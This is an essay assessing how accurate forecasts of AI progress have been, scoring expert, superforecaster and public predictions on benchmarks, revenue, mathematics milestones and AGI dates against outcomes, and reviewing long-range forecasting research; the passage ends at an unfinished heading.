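*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the dates by which researchers in 2016 thought AI had a 50 percent chance of matching people at various tasks. They chose 2024 for translating languages, which was close, since by then AI could translate common languages about as well as an untrained bilingual person. They chose 2026 for writing a high-school essay, but GPT-4 could write a good one in 2023. They were too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. Their date for driving a truck, 2027, hasn't arrived yet.

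Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, researchers gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of reaching several milestones by 2028. These included building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, both of which coding agents can already do.

Lists like this overstate how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. As of 2026, a milestone that researchers expected in 2050 can have arrived early but not late, so a list of surprises will mostly contain milestones that came sooner than expected. Forecasts of what would happen by a date that has now passed are a fairer test, because they could have been wrong in either direction.

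### Experts against superforecasters

The 2022 tournament (XPT) has the best set of such questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and four of those concerned AI's test scores. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what happened:

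| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so this is closer to one mistake counted four times. Both groups made it, though the experts' mistake was smaller. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 500 according to the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters'.

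The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which probably helped them on those questions but hurt them on AI.

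The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the end of the year. These were the mostly junior AI professionals of whom half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI scored their median answers:

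| Measure | Value when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
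| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had an easier task than it appears from the table, because OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

The same people did worse on questions about risk. They were asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models, and gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time, though this is based on only three questions.

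LEAP's panel predicted later AGI dates than the AI Digest group and expected much slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Todd, a panel member, reports that AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had forecast 32 percent by the end of that year.

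The result came even faster on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected a top score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent almost immediately.

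That miss is real but looks larger than it is. A reader's comment on the post points out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different ones between them. With so few problems, a score of 33 percent fits a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. (Todd gives 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.)

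In spring 2026, LEAP also asked participants to predict the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. The final figure for 2026 isn't in yet, but these forecasts are probably too low, since METR's measurement was already close to them in May.

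Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a model's score goes from 2 to 4 percent, its odds of solving a problem have roughly doubled. If the odds keep doubling at a steady pace, the score goes 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72 percent. Someone who sees the first two scores and adds two points each time will expect 16 percent instead of 72.

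### A problem expected in 2054

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, only one of which had been solved before 2026. VentureBeat reported that researchers in the 2023 ESPAI expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing unsolved problem such as one of these. In December 2024, after another year of progress, the median forecast was later, at about 2054.

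LEAP asked its panel a similar question in 2025. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance by the end of 2030 and 60 percent by the end of 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 21, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted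 proof might come in 2050.

ESPAI's question was about AI solving such a problem, while LEAP's also counts "substantial" assistance to human mathematicians. LEAP's milestone was therefore easier to reach, which affects the scoring and partly explains its earlier dates.

The answer to LEAP's question is "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI." The Riemann proof could fail that test. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI and had shared his work months earlier. If it holds up, the panel could reasonably decide that AI wasn't necessary. The Navier–Stokes solution avoids that difficulty because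 OpenAI's model produced it. But the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so the official answer for LEAP's earliest date, the end of 2027, could still be "no".

As predictions of what AI can do, though, the forecasts were clearly too slow. How wrong they were depends on how much probability they gave to this happening by 2026. If we spread the probability evenly over the years, ESPAI's median implies about a 4 percent chance by September 2026, and LEAP's 20 percent by 2030 implies about 5 percent. Although their headline dates were far apart, both groups would have given what happened roughly a 1-in-20 chance. One event that unlikely doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

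The later forecasts are harder to excuse. Early that summer, the best forecasters gave only 5 percent for 2026, and after Navier–Stokes was solved, LEAP's superforecasters gave 10 percent to another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year. Multiplying the two gives a half-percent chance of both. AI had already produced hundreds of new results by then, so the forecasters had enough evidence that they should have raised their probabilities more.

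### Revenue and the "AI 2027" scenario

The AI Digest group's revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Epoch AI finds that an out-of-date starting figure explains some of the gap. The question's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a better figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold from that higher figure. Tripling, which was at the top of the growth rates that many respondents expected, would have brought it to only $19 billion.

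Superforecasters' estimate of AI revenue for 2026 was too low, even after a correction to the reported figures. Todd writes that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two had already reached $100 billion by July. In October, however, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely quoted $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full. The corrected figure is about $50 billion, and Todd's July total may be too high for a similar reason. Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion by September, which brings the corrected combined rate to about $115 billion.

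The same September figure is well above the $38 billion a year that the largest AI company earns at that point in the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic's figure also includes the share of sales that its partners keep, but that share would have to be more than two-fifths of the total to bring the figure down to $38 billion.

On most other measures, events have moved more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues, who include two of its authors, estimated in August that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after its publication in April 2025, would happen between January and November 2028. That is a small delay for this subject, although the group was assessing its own work. The authors also had reason to expect a delay because, as Todd notes, the scenario described what they thought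 was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Bregman (2026) writes that the world is running five months ahead of the experts' scariest predictions. That claim fits the revenue, but the August scoring doesn't support it for *AI 2027* as a whole.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase refutes Hinton's conclusion about jobs, which a medical student might have acted on, but not his claim about how well deep learning would perform.

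Elon Musk's forecast for driverless cars was also premature. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In early 2025, Waymo was providing about 36,000 driverless rides a day in the United States, or 0.27 percent of the 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips. LEAP's median expert expects the driverless share to reach 20 percent by 2030, which would require it to double about once a year for six years. It is too soon to say whether that forecast is premature as well.

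AI Forecast Ledger also marks three of the company leaders' predictions for 2025 as missed. Musk expected AI smarter than any human, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. The ledger had settled only five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and it picks the loudest ones, so its success rate of one in five tells us little about forecasters in general. (The hit was Olympiad gold by 2025, from a bet that Eliezer Yudkowsky had made with Paul Christiano.)

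Some of the missed predictions came true late. For example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. That adjustment would have worked well for recent predictions about software, but Musk's robotaxi predictions and Hinton's warning to medical students would still have been wrong.

The people most enthusiastic about AI sometimes overestimated its progress on benchmarks. The AI Digest group forecast a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 81 percent. All the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve 87 percent of the problems, so the forecast required one model to solve more than all of them combined. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasts of two of the project's staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, were least accurate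 on RE-Bench, where AI progressed more slowly than they expected.

Forecasters have also been right to expect small effects on the economy. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while," and most other forecasters agreed. He finds that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. The AI Digest respondents were less accurate about public opinion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

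### Who has been most accurate?

Todd compared the main groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. XPT's results on AI and LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts fit the first part of this ranking. The public's FrontierMath forecasts were the furthest off.

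The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Todd gave most weight to forecasts about software, mathematics and revenue, where progress was fastest. If he had scored forecasts about robots and radiologists from 2016 onwards, the leaders would look less accurate and the cautious groups more accurate. LEAP's superforecasters were also slightly more accurate than its experts about METR's time horizon in 2026, so the difference between those two groups may be disappearing.

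Company leaders also have an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because nobody can calculate a Brier score for a date given without a probability. If Altman says "probably" and the event comes a year late, a reader can count the forecast as right or wrong, whereas the error in a superforecaster's 2.3 percent forecast for Olympiad gold can be measured.

### Do slow benchmark forecasts mean late AGI dates?

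Many people conclude from this record that the experts' AGI dates are also too late. In the AI Futures Project's simple version of the argument, the AI Digest forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030.

The word "naively" is needed, because the same survey contains evidence against the inference. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups ended up with similar scores. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. If benchmark results favoured early AGI dates, the early group should have won. (Even the organisers describe the milestone differently. The AI Futures Project says HLMI covers every cognitive task, while Epoch AI quotes a definition that covers every task and seems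 to include robotics.)

According to Epoch AI, people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland expected it around 2031. They differed mainly over how much we can infer from benchmark scores about how far away AGI is. Someone with Erdil's view can see a score rise from 40 to 94 percent without changing their forecast much.

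In XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The long-term questions were about risk, not the date of AGI, but the result shows that short-term accuracy may not identify the people to trust about the long term.

In October 2023, researchers expected a problem of the Millennium kind to take 27 years, but it took a little under three, about a ninth of the time. They expected HLMI to take 24 years. If that forecast had been wrong by the same proportion, HLMI would have arrived in about May 2026, but machines still can't do every task. The researchers' error was therefore much larger for mathematics than for the tasks machines still can't do. Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

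The benchmark record still matters. Mathematics and programming are part of every broad definition of AGI, so AI has already overcome obstacles that researchers expected to last for decades. AI also needs these skills to help with AI research. And because 90 percent of the respondents in the AI Digest comparison expected HLMI by 2040, we can't use it to judge whether someone who expects AGI in 2035 forecasts more reliably than someone who expects it in 2100.

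How much fast benchmark progress should raise a person's probability of AGI by a given date depends on how much more likely that progress is if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2065, or odds of 0.43. If they think recent results were three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then, their odds rise to 1.29, or 56 percent. If they think the results were only 1.2 times as likely, their probability rises to 34 percent. Erdil would choose a ratio near 1 and Lifland a higher one, so the same results can widen the gap between their forecasts.

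### Should a forecast keep moving in one direction?

Forecast dates for AGI have repeatedly moved earlier. According to AI Impacts, expected waiting times fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the question. Metaculus's date has moved about four decades earlier since 2020.

A forecaster who uses evidence well can't predict which way her probability will change, so her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

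Suppose she gives AGI 30 percent by the end of 2065, with a steady yearly chance of 0.9 percent. If a year passes without AGI and nothing else changes, her probability for 2065 falls slightly:

(0.30 − 0.009) / (1 − 0.009) = 0.294

If AGI arrives during the year, the probability jumps to 100 percent. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.009 × 100% + 0.991 × 29.4%, which is 30 percent again. So small moves in the same direction, year after year, can be reasonable, but for AGI they should usually be downwards, as another year passes without it. Even a date that stays the same for six years reflects some news in favour of AGI. ESPAI's date nearly did so between 2016 and 2022, and then moved 13 years earlier, which reflects a great deal of such news.

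A careful forecaster should also expect her probability to move only so much. If she starts at a probability *p*, the squares of all her changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). In 2020, Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036, so her expected total was 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. By 2022 she had moved to 35 percent. The square of that 20-point change is 0.04, nearly a third of the expected total, after two of the 16 years. One such case can be bad luck, and she had also lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. If many forecasters move this much, they were probably too sure of their original numbers.

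The surveys and websites whose forecasts moved earlier were mostly reacting to the same few events, chiefly the arrival of ChatGPT and the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so each shift should not count as separate evidence of bias. If there were only three separate pieces of news, and each was equally likely to push dates earlier or later, all three would push them in the same direction a quarter of the time.

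The dates haven't always moved earlier. ESPAI's date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and its date for a mathematics milestone moved later shortly before AI reached it. In the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016, but their date for human-level AI, 2060, was almost the same. They evidently didn't think faster near-term progress would bring human-level AI sooner.

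The size of the revisions is more worrying than their direction. ESPAI's HLMI date moved by 13 years between August 2022 and October 2023, which is more than the gap between 2065 and 2075. A group whose date can move that far in 14 months can't reliably tell which of those two dates is more likely.

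## How reliable are forecasts made decades ahead?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave decades ahead have already passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do," which is close to the modern definition of HLMI. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still can't.

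Simon had been too early before. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 39 years after the prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder of AI, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. The statistician I. J. Good allowed more time, and in 1965 thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century.

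Other early forecasts look better. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time in a five-minute conversation. No computer could do that in 2000, but GPT-4.5 far exceeded that rate in 2025, so it took at most about 75 years rather than 50. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, most of whom correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, some 40 years later.

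Most of the famous predictions of that time were too early, but the survey, which covered far more people, was not. AI Impacts thinks this kind of selection bias exists, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI predictions. It uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI.

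Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the year given a 50 percent chance if there was one, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer of a group. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something short of human level, he used that date unchanged.

In 34 of the 95 predictions, the date was 16 to 25 years away. One cynical explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but too late for anyone to check the prediction during the researcher's career.

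Repeatedly forecasting that human-level AI is 20 years away isn't necessarily foolish, though. Someone who thinks it has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year will always give it a 50 percent chance of arriving within the next 20 years. If that had been the true chance since 1950, the probability of no human-level AI by the end of 2026 would be 0.5^(76/20), or about 7 percent. That is decent evidence that the 20-year forecasts were too early, but much weaker evidence than a long list of failed predictions suggests, because they all failed for the same reason.

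Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the 30 years before and after that date, 18 percent would fall that close, so the law has little support.

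The study's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both of the groups being compared.

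Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. People trying to build AGI expected it soonest, and other AI researchers were much less likely to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. The table doesn't show which group was right.

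The study is weak evidence about modern surveys. Its predictions come from people who chose to publish one, whereas ESPAI invitations go to thousands of researchers who mostly haven't. The database also appears to count the whole of Michie's survey as one prediction. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it significant that these were made about as far ahead as the rest. But a prediction of AI by 2070 couldn't have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions had to be fairly short-range.

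The surveys' forecasts also haven't stayed at 20 years. The expected wait for HLMI in ESPAI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. The 2023 figure is in the suspicious range, as is LEAP's midpoint of 2050, which was also 24 years away when the panel gave it, but forecasts for 2065 and 2075 are well outside it.

### Bombs and borders

AGI can arrive only once, so we have to judge long-range forecasting by scored forecasts on other subjects. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes Tetlock as finding no evidence that political or economic forecasters can predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious." But the 2005 study had very little data on forecasts that long. Most of the forecasts it scored covered one to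 five years, because few of the longer ones had come due.

By 2022 some of the 25-year forecasts had. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored probabilities that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 people gave in 1997. Both groups had estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. These are the Brier scores for 25 years, where lower is better:

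| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The actual frequency, every time | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "No change", every time | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Everyone beat both simple rules, even though nobody in 1997 could have known the actual frequency. The nuclear experts did especially well, giving an average of 72 percent to the cases where a country went on to declare itself a nuclear power and 9 percent to the rest. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders.

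This is evidence of skill 25 years ahead, from people who spent about a minute on each country. But only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. They suggest that the nuclear experts did better because the engineering requirements for a bomb are much better understood than the causes of a secession. AGI is more like a secession in this respect, because researchers still disagree about what it requires.

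The forecasters' task also differed from forecasting AGI. They scored well by distinguishing between countries, such as Pakistan and Sweden, whereas someone forecasting AGI has to judge how likely a single event is by different dates, such as 2065 and 2075.

Many of them also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. A 10 percent chance in five years grows to 41 percent in 25 years if the yearly chance stays the same, but people who started at 10 percent or more mostly ended up below the result of this calculation. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stay too close to the first number they give. An AGI forecaster who starts with the next five years could make the same mistake and give too low a probability for 2075.

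Tetlock and colleagues extended their error curves beyond 25 years. On these projections, the border forecasts become no better after about 50 years than answering 50 percent to every question, while the nuclear experts still do better than that at 100 years. Beating 50 percent isn't a demanding test, because always answering "no change" also did so at 25 years on both subjects.

### Whether a technology arrives, and when

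Forecasts about technology are more relevant to AGI than forecasts about borders, and their results at first look encouraging. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts for 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

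Kott and Perconti compare this with three earlier studies. Albright checked forecasts from 1967 about technology in 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 forecasts about mental health care, nine predicting that something would happen and nine predicting that something wouldn't. Fye and colleagues looked at many technology forecasts that each named a year.

| Study | Years ahead | What the forecaster had to get right | Result |
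|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | Whether it happened by 2000 | About 80% right for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Whether it happened by 2011 | 13 of 18 right |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–29 | Whether a working system existed by 2020 | 0.76 on average |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Roughly which year it happened | 14% right |

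(Thirteen out of 18 is less impressive than it looks. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.)

The gap between 76 and 14 percent is partly due to the studies' different definitions of success. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast for 2020 as right if the technology arrived at any time before then. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within a margin around the predicted year, equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. By their rule, a forecast made in 2026 of AGI in 2072 would be right if AGI arrived between about 2058 and 2086. Few forecasts met even this standard, and Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

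A median date for AGI deserves less trust than a statement that AGI will probably exist by some late year. The 30/60 pair is especially unreliable because it is so precise about timing.

Even the 0.76 needs careful interpretation. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available," and they left out statements too vague to judge. They didn't compare the forecasters with a simple prediction rule. They also didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, so a forecaster could have scored well by predicting laser-guided shells and leaving out anything harder.

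Forecasts about information technology were more accurate in both their study and Albright's. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. AI has similar trends, but nobody knows what point on them corresponds to AGI.

### Experts against cost curves

If a forecast's accuracy comes mostly from following the trend, we may not need the expert. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six energy technologies by comparing earlier forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts were experts' own estimates. Others came from models that used either Moore's law, by which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, or Wright's law, by which it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles.

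The models' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their midpoints were closer to it. Both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost every technology. For costs in 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying given their record.

Forecasts of wind power costs show how quickly such estimates can go out of date. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell far faster after 2015 than experts had predicted that year. By 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the 2015 survey had suggested. The long-range forecast changed substantially in response to a few years of news, as ESPAI's HLMI date did between 2022 and 2023.

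Experts sometimes overestimate technology too, as the XPT forecasters did with hydrogen and carbon removal. We also can't simply replace AGI surveys with a cost curve, because AGI doesn't have a price to plot yet.

But experts may be more useful if we ask them about a technology's features instead of asking for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customising they needed. A model then turned the answers into a rate of cost decline, based on how the costs of similar technologies had changed. When they tried it on solar and wind power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

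An AGI version of Sievert and colleagues' method would ask researchers what current systems lack, then use a model to estimate the date. However, there are no earlier AGIs to learn from, whereas Sievert and colleagues could study many technologies whose costs had already fallen. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh also favour models over expert judgement after studying five famous AI predictions, but five cases are too few to establish that models are more reliable.

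### Can anyone learn to forecast AGI?

Some experts have remarkable intuition. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. It also describes how Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and still felt sure after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

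The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had expected to disagree about expertise, since Klein had spent his career studying its successes and Kahneman its failures. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a good guide to whether either condition is met.

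AI research partly meets the first condition, because computing gets cheaper and benchmark scores rise in fairly regular ways. But forecasters need clues to how far away AGI is, and nobody has seen which clues come before it.

Forecasts made decades ahead don't meet the second condition at all. A researcher who starts making 40-year forecasts at 25 will be 65 before the first one can be checked. Researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, so their intuition about next month's experiment may be excellent. But that gives us no reason to trust their intuition about 2065, even though they may feel just as confident about it.

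Armstrong and Sotala compared AI prediction with a longer list of conditions and found only one clearly in its favour, that people expect some errors. They suggest breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that resolve sooner. They also distinguish "grind", progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can often predict how long grind will take. Their example of insight that nobody could schedule was the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, more than 20 years before the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to solve a problem of that kind. The unpredictability of insight is therefore not a reason to assume a late date.

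### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues warn that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. They want the institutions that make forecasts to be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip makers later used the prediction as a timetable. Each company invested to keep up because it expected its competitors to do so. A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2035 could similarly attract money and researchers.

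Forecasts can also slow AI development. The optimism of the 1960s led to disappointment, and in the 1970s the British and American governments cut funding for AI. A credible forecast of dangerous AI might persuade governments to restrict it, and the forecast would then look wrong because governments had acted on it.

This can leave a forecaster with no way to publish an honest number without causing harm. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2075 if nobody publishes a forecast, and governments respond to every ten points of published probability with precautions that lower the chance by five points. Publishing 60 percent would then lower the real chance to 30 percent. Only a forecast of 40 percent would still be right after publication, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40.

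Forecasters can avoid the problem by adding a condition, such as that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but then we can't score the forecast if somebody does. Kott and Perconti partly solved the problem for weapons by asking whether a system worked, not whether an army had bought it, which removed one political decision from the question. Definitions of AGI based on capability similarly remove decisions about adoption, but the forecast still depends on whether the research is funded.

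### Why is there no 40-year record?

Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, and concluded that we can learn very little from old ones. He also commissioned a new study of them, but found its results hard to learn from too.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines." Depending on how that phrase is read, a chess computer might qualify, or no machine that existed in 2000 might. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Muehlhauser's sources had no figure for that exact year.

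Most importantly, forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so we can't check their calibration. They also had little reason to be careful, since even the sponsors of the most prominent studies seem never to have checked whether the forecasts came true.

There is almost no track record for probabilities given 40 or more years ahead. Turing looked 50 years ahead but didn't say how sure he was. Michie's respondents chose dates without giving probabilities. Good did give a rough probability, "more likely than not", but it was a single forecast and covered only 35 years.

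Tetlock's 1997 group did give proper probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on nuclear proliferation gave 29 percent within 50 years and 40 percent within 100, and the others gave 30 and 42 percent. Those forecasts come due in 2047 and 2097, and even then we will be able to check the group's accuracy on only one event.

If someone asked forecasters a large and varied set of questions today, to be scored at the end of 2065, we would get the results at the same time as we learned whether AGI exists by then.

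### Are such forecasts better than nothing?

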